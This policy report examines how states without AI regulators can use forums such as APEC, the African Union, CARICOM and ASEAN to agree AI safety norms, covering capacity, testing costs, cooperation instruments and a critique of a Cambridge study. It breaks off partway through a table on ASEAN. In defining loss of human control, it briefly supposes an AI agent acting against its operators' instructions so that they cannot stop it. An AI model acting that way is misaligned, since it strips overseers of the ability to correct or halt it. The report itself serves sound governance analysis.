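# How states without AI regulators can use regional and economic forums to agree AI safety norms

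## States without an AI regulator and the commitments they could make

Regional and economic forums are standing bodies through which governments meet and adopt joint texts. Examples include APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation), ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), the African Union and CARICOM (the Caribbean Community). Governments have long used them for trade, health and telecoms questions that no member could settle alone, and have recently begun to use them for AI.

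Most of the governments in these forums have no AI regulator, meaning a public body whose main legal duty is to set or enforce rules on AI systems, but their citizens still use AI. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) found that more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. The most advanced products run on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The developers of these models are based in a few host states, whose governments can regulate them directly, while other governments have to find another way to influence them.

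One option for a state without an AI regulator is to agree AI safety norms with other governments that also lack one. An AI safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, about preventing serious harm from AI systems. Such harm may come from misuse (a criminal gets a model to write malware), malfunction (a hospital system misreads scans), or loss of human control (an AI agent acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it). Before agreeing to a norm, a government needs to know whether it could meet the commitment with the resources it has.

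### No regulator, or no capacity?

A state without an AI regulator can still have the capacity to oversee AI. Singapore has had no AI regulator, yet few governments know more about testing AI, and bodies with other main duties do the work. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees telecoms and media, ran a 2025 pilot with the AI Verify Foundation that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers. The same year, the Health Sciences Authority revised its guidelines on medical software to cover machine learning, under a 2007 health products law.

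Timor-Leste also has no AI regulator, but its situation is otherwise different. It has no national AI strategy or consolidated data protection law, and its government is still occupied with basic infrastructure. The comparison comes from *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a joint survey by the non-profit AI Safety Asia and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The survey drew on desk research and six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025, and closed in June 2025. Six of the eleven Southeast Asian states had published a national AI strategy (Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Viet Nam and the Philippines). Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not, though Cambodia had released a draft for comment. The country profiles reflect what the panellists thought important, so they are a better guide to priorities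 than to how well anything works.

Even in the five countries without a strategy, a government body is usually responsible for AI. In Brunei it is the telecoms authority, and in Cambodia it is the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications. Brunei's authority gathered 25 experts, who produced a draft voluntary guide in three months, with principles much like those in ASEAN's guide. So a small state without a regulator can write a respectable text quickly, but it needs a different kind of staff to check whether anyone follows it.

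*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, divides AI governance capacity into five parts: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skilled people, and institutions. A regulator would fall under institutions, so creating one does not by itself improve the other four. The study also sorts developing countries into types. In its typology, most African Union members put development first, while Pacific and Caribbean islands rely on templates from UNESCO or regional bodies. The typology is useful for the islands but less so for ASEAN, which it treats as a single type despite the wide differences between Singapore and Timor-Leste.

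### What the counts show

Nobody seems to keep a list of AI regulators, so this section counts AI laws instead. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August, lists six economies outside the European Union with a law that covers AI across all sectors. Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan and Viet Nam passed theirs in 2025 and Uzbekistan in 2026. The EU's 27 members bring the total to 33. This total is rough because it leaves out China, which has separate binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and includes Japan, whose law carries no penalties.

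National AI strategies are more common than AI laws, and new ones now come largely from poorer countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using data from the consultancy Oxford Insights, found that emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024. Recent additions include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. The data show whether a strategy was published, not whether it was implemented. For Africa alone, Intelpoint's *Only 16 African countries have launched national AI strategies* counts 16 of 54 countries as of July 2025, but it does not explain its method and lists Nigeria both as still drafting a strategy and as having launched one. The true number is probably near 16, but this count is too unreliable to base an argument on.

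Staff are harder to count. The nearest proxy is whether data protection authorities consider their budgets sufficient for hiring, training, handling complaints and investigations. The World Bank reports that 43 per cent of authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budget was sufficient, against 15 per cent in high-income countries. Agencies everywhere have reason to say they are underfunded, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either figure. A separate World Bank assessment of 53 economies in 2025, based on regulators' own answers, found that countries at every income level fell short of the minimum practices needed to enforce their data protection rules.

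Two measures partly show where testing facilities exist. The first is Stanford HAI's count of publicly backed AI supercomputers. By 2025, Europe and Central Asia had 44, Latin America and the Caribbean 8, the Middle East and North Africa 3, and South Asia 2. These machines are for training large models, and testing a model takes much less computing power. The second measure is whether a state has an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate them. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of these institutes. India and China have their own bodies outside it.

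### Why testing is hard for these governments

AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. Dias interviewed 20 people who do this work in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia for *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a paper for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Twenty interviews cannot show how common each obstacle to assurance is, and people who sell or study assurance will tend to want more of it, but the obstacles they describe are specific enough to check.

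BBQ, a standard test of social bias in language models, covers race, religion, disability and several other categories, but not caste. Before a team could use it to test models in India, they had to review the question templates by hand and add or remove some, have people check that the new ones made sense locally, machine-translate the templates into seven languages, have translators correct the results, and devise new scoring. This work matters for safety as well as fairness. In 2025 Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and other governments jointly tested models in ten languages and concluded that safeguards were weaker outside English.

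The cost of testing AI models is a real obstacle, but perhaps a smaller one than it looks. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. Access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of processor time. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI, but a tester can rent computing power abroad or query a model over the internet, and the UK and Singaporean institutes provide free testing software. States still have to pay for people who can design a test and interpret the result, and budgets vary widely, though the available figures are not strictly comparable. Initial allocations for trust and safety were about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the UK's institute in 2025.

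Existing law can also be an obstacle. A Kenyan research group, AICE Africa, found that data protection rules kept it from moving test data across borders, so it adopted a costly technique that leaves the data on local devices. Fear of retaliation is another obstacle. Some foreign governments threatened tariffs in response to the EU's AI Act, and Dias doubts that states dependent on foreign aid could withstand similar threats. This is conjecture, since few of those states have tried to regulate AI, but the risk of retaliation may be part of the reason they haven't.

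### What a forum can produce

Forums have five main instruments for turning a shared worry into something members can act on.

A declaration is a joint statement of aims. Seventeen Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted one on AI in Cartagena in August 2024, and 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali in April 2025. A guideline goes further and describes what ministries or companies should do, as ASEAN's guide on AI governance does. Both are soft law, which means that governments adopt them without a legal duty to follow them.

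A technical standard sets out requirements precise enough to check. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 lists the policies and procedures an organisation should have for managing AI risks. Standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory. They also need conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets the standard. Because anyone can issue a certificate, there is also accreditation, in which an authorised body formally confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent.

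A recognition arrangement is an agreement on whose test results or certificates to accept. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first AI treaty, and countries outside Europe, including Peru, Uruguay and Japan, have signed it. However, a treaty does not guarantee uniform rules. This one lets each party decide whether to apply its obligations to private companies directly or take other measures.

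These instruments use three ways of cooperating, and the example of an electric kettle shows how they differ. Suppose two neighbouring countries each want kettles that do not start fires.

Under harmonisation, two countries adopt the same rule, such as a requirement that every kettle switch itself off when it boils dry. The manufacturer then has only one design to make, but it may still have to pay for two tests, because each country can insist on its own laboratory.

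Under mutual recognition, two countries agree to accept each other's test reports or certificates, so a kettle that passes in one can be sold in the other without a second test. Their rules can be the same or different. If one country requires an automatic switch and the other a fireproof casing, they may accept both designs by citing functional equivalence, the claim that different rules or institutions can achieve the same regulatory outcome. Each country has to trust the other's laboratories, and a country without a laboratory has no test results of its own to offer in return.

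Reliance suits that country better. Its consumer authority bases its own decision on the neighbour's assessment of the kettle and stays responsible for that decision. The neighbour does not have to accept anything in exchange. Medicines regulators routinely work this way. For a state that cannot test AI models, reliance is the most realistic of the three, but somebody has to publish the assessment or at least share it, which is easy to overlook in the kettle example.

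### Who would have to act

Possible AI safety commitments differ most in who has to change their behaviour. A government can commit to acting itself, to making people and offices within its borders act, or to getting a company on another continent to act. The table shows what each kind of commitment would require.

| Who must act | Commitment | Legal power | Skill | Existing body that might supply them |
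|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign developers | Test models before release | Power to make market access depend on test evidence | Model evaluation, local languages | Seldom any; a consumer authority may have the power without the skill |
| Foreign developers | Report serious incidents | Power to demand information from a company abroad | Sorting reports, basic cybersecurity | Data authority for leaks of personal data; telecoms or cybercrime authority for attacks |
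| Public buyers | Put safety conditions in contracts | Procurement rules, usually in force already | Contract drafting, reading test reports | Finance ministry or procurement office |
| Domestic users | Keep a person able to overrule the system | Instructions to officials; sector rules for banks, hospitals and utilities | Knowledge of the workplace more than of AI | Health ministry, central bank, data authority |
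| The state | Name a contact point | Cabinet decision | Availability, some technical literacy | Telecoms authority or digital ministry |
| The state | Share information with other members | Permission to disclose, with safeguards for personal data and trade secrets | Clear reporting | Digital ministry, advised by the data authority |
| The state | Limit its own uses of AI | Cabinet directive; often a statute for police and army | Keeping an inventory of systems | Cabinet office, with auditors or courts as a check |

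Authorities in countries without an AI law have already made foreign technology companies change how they operate. In January 2026 the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, over its link to sexually explicit content generated without consent. It lifted the ban five days later, after xAI strengthened its safeguards. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises for a digital identity scheme.

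These cases, which the World Bank collects as proof that existing law already applies to AI, show only that authorities can act after launch, against a harm that people can see. A consumer office would receive no complaints about a model that can help someone build a weapon until it was too late, which is the argument for testing before release. Both countries are also sizeable markets. Even in Nigeria, which is larger than either, Meta said it might leave after a tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against it in 2025. Italy fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and has neither collected the money nor had the data deleted. A Caribbean state of 100,000 people is unlikely to do better by itself.

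Several trade agreements, including the Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP), also restrict governments from demanding a company's source code or algorithms. A state that has signed one should check the exceptions before it commits to any inspections in a forum. The African Continental Free Trade Area's digital protocol, however, preserves regulators' power to inspect and audit algorithms for public interest reasons.

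Public purchasing requires far less new legal drafting. In 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that buy "high-impact" AI to require continuous impact assessments, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. A small state can quickly copy such clauses into its own tenders, but a large supplier may refuse them because it loses little by walking away. Suppliers are most likely to accept conditions that add almost no work or expense, such as handing over a certificate or test report already produced for a bigger customer.

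Human oversight falls mostly to bodies with no special knowledge of AI, but this is not a great drawback. A health ministry knows who reads the scans in its hospitals and how rushed they are. Data authorities can restrict how private organisations use AI. In 2023, Senegal's refused a company permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition. Almost all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database have a data protection law, and 43 require organisations to inform people who are subject to an automated decision. But informing people is a much weaker safeguard than giving an official the time and authority to reverse the decision, because it does nothing to correct a malfunction.

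A state can commit to limits on its own conduct without any foreign company's consent, but these commitments can still be difficult for the government. The World Bank describes a system, introduced to make government decisions more transparent, that denied a 67-year-old widow subsidised food grain because it had confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar exclusions. A ministry that promises its neighbours to limit such uses will have to police its own colleagues, and it will need someone outside the cabinet to hold it to its promise. Colombia's Constitutional Court played a similar role in August 2024 when it laid down principles for judges who use generative AI. The body that runs the judiciary then issued guidance to match.

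### An illustration: the five-person digital unit

The figures below are invented to illustrate how much of this a small government could do. A ministry of communications has a digital unit of five people, each with 200 working days a year after leave and training, for a total of 1,000 days. Government websites, digital identity and payments take up 800 of those days, which leaves 200 for AI. The last column assumes that ten members of a forum split the work equally.

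| Commitment | How the days add up | Days alone | Days if ten states pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Mailbox, directory, two drills | 15 | |
| Sharing information | Four notes a year at 5 days | 20 | |
| Limits on own uses | 15 systems at 2 days, plus a 10-day annual report | 40 | |
| Procurement conditions | 10 purchases at 4 days, plus 10 days on clauses | 50 | |
| Human oversight | 5 site visits at 5 days, plus 10 days of training | 35 | |
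| Incident reports | 30 reports at 1 day, plus 5 serious cases at 10 days | 80 | 18 |
| Testing before release | 4 models at 150 days | 600 | 60 |

The first five commitments take 160 days of work, which the unit can manage alone. Incident reports would add 80 days, and the total of 240 would be more than it can manage. If all ten members shared a desk where each report was read once, the unit would contribute 8 of those 80 days and spend another 10 following up at home, bringing its total to 178.

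The unit could not test frontier models even if it pooled the work with other members. Testing would add 60 days and bring its total to 238, and its staff, who maintain websites, cannot evaluate a frontier model however much time they have. If a safety institute in a host state shared its results, the unit could rely on those instead. Reading four reports at 3 days each would take 12 days. The ten members could also jointly run tests in their own languages, at 25 days per model, and the unit's share for four models would be 10 days. Its total would then be 200 days. The forum's own meetings could easily take another 12, and the unit would have to review three fewer purchases to make time for them.

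The order of priorities also depends on the budget. If the unit had only 100 days, it could spend 75 of them acting as contact point, sharing information and limiting the government's own uses of AI. The remaining 25 would be too few to check procurement or human oversight in full, but enough to cover its 18 days at the shared incident desk. Poorer members may therefore have reason to join a pooled service before they can carry out all their commitments at home.

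The plan's weakest point is staffing. If one person resigns, the unit loses 200 days, its entire allowance for AI, and Dias's account of skilled people leaving for better pay abroad suggests that resignations will happen. That year, everything the unit had promised to do alone would lapse, but the shared desk would continue reading reports because nine other members support it.

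## Choosing a forum: members, decision rules and record on AI

A shared incident desk needs governments to pay for it and an organisation to run it. Most states without an AI regulator already belong to several forums, and founding a new one would take years, so they will probably choose an existing one. Many have no other seat in AI governance. *Pragmatic pluralism*, a University of Cambridge study (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), reports that ASEAN's secretary-general said in 2024 that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, were missing from the major AI governance initiatives.

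### What to find out first

A forum's membership determines which states could share the work of testing AI. Ten island states that buy the same hospital software could share one test report, and states with a common language could test chatbots in that language together. A more varied membership makes agreement harder, but it may include a government with a testing laboratory and staff to spare.

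Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so a forum that includes both host states is a natural place to ask for test results and warnings about incidents. But a host state can also weaken what the forum adopts. APEC leaders' 2025 declaration, unlike the previous year's, did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization, and analysts saw US views reflected in the text, according to The Tribune's *Asia-Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits as APEC Summit concludes* (2025).

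The decision rule determines how far one member can weaken a text. Under consensus, a text passes only if nobody objects, so a single government can remove a sentence that all the others want. If the forum votes, the other members can overrule the objector, but that government never accepted the norm and may ignore it.

A forum's decisions legally bind its members only if its founding treaty allows for binding decisions or the members ratify a new treaty. Even a binding decision may give a ministry no power over a foreign company until the national parliament passes a law.

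Someone also has to keep the list of contact points current, chase late replies and pay for interpreters. If a single member covers the cost, the service may end when that member loses interest. Attendance also costs money. Turobov and colleagues quote a 2024 African Union complaint that most meetings take place in cities in developed countries, where travel is expensive. For a ministry with 200 working days a year for AI, a modest forum that meets nearby or online may be more useful than a famous one.

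### Six forums compared

| Forum | Members | US and China inside? | How it decides | Power to bind members | Staff and money | Main AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | 21 economies around the Pacific | Both | Consensus | None | Small secretariat in Singapore; members' contributions | AI Initiative 2026–2030; Chengdu and Shenzhen texts of 2026 |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Consensus | None | No permanent secretariat; the country holding the presidency does the work | AI Principles, 2019 |
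| African Union | 55 states | Neither | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails | Treaties bind the states that ratify them | Commission in Addis Ababa; relies heavily on donors | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 |
| CARICOM | 15 full members | Neither | Unanimity among heads of government | Heads' decisions bind governments, but need national law to reach companies | Secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana; members and donors | Little of its own; UNESCO's 2021 Caribbean roadmap |
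| Pacific Islands Forum | 18 states and territories | Neither | Consensus | Treaties bind the states that ratify them | Secretariat in Suva, Fiji; Australia and New Zealand are the largest contributors | Lagatoi Declaration, 2023, on digital development in general |
| Latin American and Caribbean ministerial summits on AI | Varies by meeting | Neither | Consensus | None | No permanent secretariat; support from UNESCO and the development bank CAF | Santiago declaration, 2023; Montevideo declaration, 2024 |

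None of the six forums includes both the United States and China and can also produce binding texts. Two have both countries as members, and three others can produce binding texts but have neither country as a member.

However, a forum's treaty can include protocols for outside states to join. In 1985 the Pacific forum adopted a treaty to keep its region free of nuclear weapons, although none of its members had any. The treaty entered into force 16 months later, with protocols for the nuclear powers. The Soviet Union and China had ratified theirs by 1989, and Britain and France followed in the 1990s. The United States signed in 1996 but did not ratify. A group of states without frontier AI developers could write a similar protocol for the states that host them, and might get a similarly mixed response. Compliance would be harder to check, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion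 from far away but cannot see whether a company has tested its model.

Of the six forums, CARICOM has the strongest legal powers over its members. Its 2001 treaty makes decisions of the heads of government binding, and the Caribbean Court of Justice can rule on disputes about the treaty. Governments still have to follow their own constitutional procedures before a decision creates duties for people or companies, but this would hardly matter for a commitment that a cabinet can carry out alone, such as naming a contact point. CARICOM has so far made little use of these powers for AI, and the region's best-known text on the subject, the 2021 roadmap, came from UNESCO.

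Latin America has plenty of declarations on AI but no standing body to carry them out. At Santiago in 2023, ministers agreed to set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI. The following year, summits in Cartagena and Montevideo produced declarations within about two months of each other. A government can join such a process quickly and cheaply, but whether the commitments are carried out depends on the next host's enthusiasm, and the process has no staff to run an incident desk between meetings.

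A state can also use two forums together. Papua New Guinea belongs to both APEC and the Pacific Islands Forum. It could share an incident desk with its island neighbours and, in APEC, ask the United States and China for incident warnings on those neighbours' behalf. African states have a similar route through the African Union's seat in the G20. CARICOM has no seat in APEC or the G20 and would need a friendly member to speak for it.

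### What APEC has agreed on AI

APEC's members call themselves economies because they include Hong Kong and Taiwan. EyeShenzhen, a news site in the city that hosted the 2026 summit, describes five levels of work, from the top down: leaders, ministers, senior officials, committees and working groups, and the secretariat. An official from a small digital ministry would mostly deal with two working-level groups, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group. A proposal that starts there has to overcome any objections from the 21 members at each level on its way up.

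APEC leaders adopted the AI Initiative 2026–2030 at their meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, from 31 October to 1 November 2025. In it, APEC (2025) encourages each member to review its own AI readiness and the impact of AI so that it can identify its priorities. These reviews are voluntary and have no common set of questions, so it will be hard to compare countries. A government worried about safety could still use its review to find out, for instance, which hospitals and utilities depend on AI and whether anyone there can switch it off.

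The two working-level groups will review progress at a joint meeting every year, with a final review in 2030. Members are supposed to share what they have done. Because the initiative has no numerical targets, a member could report three workshops and a training course each year and nobody could say whether this was enough. The annual meeting does at least give a small state a fixed date to raise a subject.

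South Korea is also setting up an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and information-sharing. It will pay for the centre and run it independently, and the leaders only acknowledged its decision. This avoids a budget argument among 21 governments, but gives the other members no formal say in whether the centre teaches officials to evaluate AI models or only to use them.

The word "risk" does not appear in the initiative, but it soon appeared in other APEC texts. Digital ministers met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026. The Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026) lists data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI as risks. The ministers called for members to exchange information about these risks and encouraged industry to improve its accountability. Their strongest language was about scams, which they viewed with "deep concern".

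A high-level forum on AI, also in Chengdu, produced a second text the next day. In APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), members encourage one another to consider policies that address risks, and commit to regular policy dialogues on AI in the Digital Economy Steering Group. Those dialogues could cover safety, but the mood at the forum was not especially favourable. According to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026), participants said that the next challenge was to turn AI into practical benefits rather than to develop more powerful models. Developers are still building more powerful models, and a forum that concentrates on adoption may do little to address the dangers of those models.

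APEC's leaders took up the subject in November, adopting the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (Xinhua, 2026) on the 19th (Chinese version: *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望*, 川观新闻, 2026). They encouraged members to deal with risks that include the deliberate use of AI for malicious purposes. They also reaffirmed that cooperation in APEC is voluntary, non-binding and by consensus, and described the organisation as an incubator of ideas. The title of a separate text, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026), reflects APEC's main interest in the technology.

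Misuse of AI, which the 2025 initiative did not mention, therefore entered the leaders' text within about a year. Officials from a state that wants APEC to discuss AI misuse can point to words that Washington and Beijing have both accepted, though those words do not oblige either government to do anything.

### "Secure" and "reliable", but seldom "safe"

In the AI Initiative, leaders used "secure", "reliable" and "trustworthiness", but never "safe" or "safety". "Safe" appears once in the Chengdu Statement, describing the digital environment, and never in the forum statement of the following day. The Shenzhen text is harder to judge in Chinese, because *anquan* can mean safety or security. The leaders applied the word to energy, food, transport, digital transactions and the innovation ecosystem, but not directly to AI.

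Officials have used the word "safe" more freely in speech. Two days before the leaders adopted their text, Chen Xu, who chaired APEC's senior officials, said that members were focused on the safe deployment of AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). The Chinese minister who opened the Chengdu forum also called for AI that is "open, safe and people-centered". Some of this difference may come from translation, since both men represent China.

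The choice between "security", "reliability", "trust" and "safety" matters because the words mean different things. Security usually means protecting a system from people who want to break into it or tamper with it. Reliability means that the system does its job consistently. Trust is an attitude of the users, and advertising can raise it. A model can be secure, reliable and trusted but still unsafe, for example if it gives a customer accurate instructions for making a nerve agent.

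AI safety norms address three kinds of harm: misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. APEC's texts now cover misuse, but only as a problem for governments to deal with. They contain no request that developers find out before release what a malicious customer could do with a model. The word "reliable" covers part of malfunction. The texts don't address loss of human control, which can happen without an attacker or a malicious user. They also contain no commitments to report serious incidents to other governments or to keep a person able to overrule the system.

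An official could argue that "trustworthiness" already includes safety. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework supports this reading because it lists "safe" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, separately from "secure and resilient". But another member could read the word more narrowly and, because APEC decides by consensus, block a project on testing frontier models by saying that APEC leaders had never asked for one.

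Nine APEC members, including the United States and China, accepted the word "safety" in 2019, when G20 leaders welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. One of the principles deals with "robustness, security and safety". Later politics may explain why APEC avoided the term. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, less than five months before the Gyeongju summit. This explanation is inferred only from the dates, and any of APEC's 21 members could have had its own objection.

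Turobov and colleagues treat the 2019 principles, which later G20 declarations have reaffirmed, as a minimum that rival states can accept. They also see some value in the American boycott of the 2025 summit, because members kept working together on technical questions. That reading is generous from the standpoint of a state that needs something from the United States. The United States cannot promise anyone test results at a summit it does not attend, and the principles contain no procedure for requesting them.

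In APEC, the call for members to exchange information about data breaches, scams and misuse is probably the best opening. Ministers are already worried about scams, and criminals use AI to clone voices and write convincing messages. A group of members could start by sharing reports of such cases through their contact points. If this worked, they could use the same contacts to report other serious AI incidents, without first persuading all 21 members to adopt the word "safety".

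### The African Union's strategy and its slow treaty

The African Union has been more willing to discuss safety. In a note for consultations on its AI strategy, it called for AI that is "ethical, trustworthy, safe and inclusive", as Turobov and colleagues report. Minimising risks is one of the five focus areas of the Continental AI Strategy that members adopted in July 2024, alongside capturing the benefits of AI, building capability, attracting investment and cooperating. In 2019, African ministers had called for an expert group to develop a common approach, so the strategy took five years even though it is not binding.

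The African Union's continental AI strategy covers 2025 to 2030, and its first phase is largely about national strategies, institutions and raising money. There is little evidence of implementation. Intelpoint's rough count of 16 national AI strategies includes some that are older than the continental one, such as those of Mauritius (2018) and Egypt (2021), so the total is not a measure of what the African Union achieved. The Kigali declaration of April 2025 proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be financed from public, private and philanthropic sources.

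Turobov and colleagues see an advantage in setting goals beyond present capacity. They say the African Union uses its ambitions to negotiate for help on its own terms, as when it asked the EU to train African regulators or worked with UNESCO on AI training for the media. This is a reasonable use of a strategy, but it works only if the partners provide the help, and it gives those partners influence over what African officials learn first.

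Members could instead turn part of the strategy into a treaty, but the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection is a discouraging precedent. Members adopted it in Malabo in June 2014, and it needed 15 ratifications, from a membership of more than 50, to enter into force. Senegal ratified it in 2016, but it was still two ratifications short when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth in May 2023, and the convention entered into force the next month, almost nine years after its adoption.

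An AI treaty adopted in 2027 would take effect in about 2036 if it took as long as the Malabo Convention, and it would bind only the states that had ratified it. Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Egypt, which have some of Africa's largest digital markets, were not parties to the convention when it entered into force.

Those four countries did not have to wait for the convention, since each had its own data protection law by the end of June 2023. The convention's rules could spread without it, and it may not have been the most important influence, because the EU's data protection law was also a popular model. Members that want an AI safety norm soon could agree a short model text that ministries can adopt by circular or cabinet decision, and keep a treaty for obligations that need one. Ratification can be much faster when a small group cares about the subject and only eight signatories need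 to ratify, as with the Pacific's nuclear treaty.

### Do different rules produce the same results?

APEC and the African Union are so different that shared rules look unlikely. Turobov and colleagues argue that the forums can still cooperate because they already achieve similar outcomes by different means. If this functional equivalence were real, a state could accept its neighbour's approach without asking it to change its laws.

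The researchers collected 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024, ranging from leaders' declarations to press releases: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. They used a language model to help sort the contents by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They also drew a network that links a forum to a theme if the forum's documents mention that theme at least eight times.

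All four forums reached that threshold on ten themes, including digital transformation, gender equality, education, work and climate policy. Three of the four shared another five, including data governance, cybersecurity and AI ethics. AI safety is not among these fifteen. The study includes a theme called "AI risks", which has 19 mentions in the African Union's documents and 14 in the G20's, or about one mention for every five documents in each case. That theme was not among the top 15 for APEC or ASEAN.

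This is good evidence that the forums talk about many of the same subjects, but the study's conclusion goes further. When it announced the study, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), where the authors work, described an approach that "achieves equivalent AI safety and accountability outcomes". But a document can show only what a forum wants or promises, such as a reduction in bias, and not whether it happened.

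The study's descriptions are often firmer than the passages they are based on, and its examples on bias show how wide the gap can be.

| Forum | What the study describes | The document behind it | What the passage amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | Regulatory experiments | A 2023 publication on avoiding bias | Controlled trials "can offer" a balanced solution |
| ASEAN | Mandatory safeguards | Its voluntary guide on AI governance | Organisations using AI "should" have safeguards |
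| African Union | Closing social gaps | The 2024 African Digital Compact | Members will "work towards" reducing bias |
| G20 | A requirement for representative data | A 2024 declaration by culture ministers | AI systems ought to use varied data |

None of these passages reports a test, an inspection or a change in how any system treated people. Robustness tests before an AI system goes into use would be very relevant to safety, but the APEC passage on them, from a 2021 economic report, says only that governments "could" work with companies on a standard.

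The study also applies the concept of equivalence too loosely. It contrasts APEC and the G20, which want data to move across borders, with ASEAN and the African Union, which want more control over it, yet it calls these approaches equivalent because each suits its own members. By that standard, almost any two policies would be equivalent. An African ministry that wants to keep health data at home and an American company that wants to export it have different aims, and an incident desk that handles both countries' data would have to choose between them.

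Chile, Mexico and Peru are members of APEC. The study wrongly counts Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay as members too, but those four cannot raise anything there because they do not belong to it.

Turobov and colleagues answer four objections, including the charge that pluralism is only a polite name for fragmentation. They reply that systems are fragmented when they cannot work together, and that different systems can work together if governments learn to translate between them. This is right in principle, and mutual recognition works this way for many products. But somebody has to do the translation, and a state with no testing staff is badly placed to judge whether a foreign audit and a foreign trial are equally good.

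The researchers also answer critics who say that voluntary frameworks without penalties are hardly governance at all. They respond that a country without trained staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, however severe the penalty. Forums that combine rules with training may therefore get more compliance than a strict law that is never put into practice, and members can hold one another to account. This is surely true for a ministry like the five-person unit, but training does nothing about a government or company that would rather not comply. The study also has no compliance figures to compare the two approaches. *The Case for Regional AI Governance* (Tomar, 2026) also supports regional governance but is more critical of voluntary promises, arguing that they have failed to keep pace with the spread of AI.

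Critics also fear a race to the bottom, in which countries attract AI companies by offering weaker rules. Turobov and colleagues instead see the forums competing to build skills and attract high-quality investment, and point out that companies care about more than the cost of compliance. Their evidence again comes from what the forums have written. No government is likely to announce that it plans to attract companies with lax rules, so the absence of such plans from the documents is weak evidence against a race to the bottom.

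The last objection is that other countries should copy the EU's rules because those rules are enforceable. The reply is that few countries do. By the study's count, the EU formally recognised only 16 foreign systems as adequate in the seven years after its data protection law took effect. Members of a regional forum help to write its texts and may be more committed to them. This is a fair criticism of expecting the whole world to pass European law, but it does not show that the regional alternatives work better. The criticism matters for small states, which would not have the staff to administer a copy of the AI Act.

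By July 2026 the project had grown to cover 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) again reported shared priorities. The larger sample strengthens the finding about priorities, but it cannot show whether the policies achieved results.

To settle it, governments would have to measure something outside the documents. With the two kettle designs, they could count the fires in each country. For AI, two members could put the same harmful requests, in their own languages, to the chatbots their public services use, and compare how often each one complies. If both countries get similarly low rates, one using audits and the other supervised trials, they have a reason to accept each other's method for that risk.

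## From voluntary guide to safety network and treaty: the ASEAN case

Two ASEAN members that wanted to compare how often their public chatbots comply with harmful requests could build on what ASEAN has already agreed. Since 2024 ASEAN governments have adopted two guides and a roadmap on AI, agreed to create a safety network and signed a treaty that covers AI. They have also used the word "safety" more freely than APEC's leaders, although seven ASEAN states also belong to APEC. ASEAN's already varied membership became more varied in October 2025, when Timor-Leste joined as the eleventh member.

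Only the treaty creates legal duties, and it has not yet taken effect.

| Date | Text or decision | Who agreed it | Legal effect | Practical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | Digital ministers | None | A common template for ministries and companies |
| January 2025 | Guide on generative AI; Responsible AI Roadmap | Digital ministers | None | Advice on chatbots and image generators; a plan to 2030 |
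| 26 October 2025 | Declaration on an AI Safety Network | Heads of government | Not binding, but gives ministers a task | Malaysia starts to design the network |
| January 2026 | Endorsement of the network, with Kuala Lumpur as its seat | Digital ministers | None | The network has a host |
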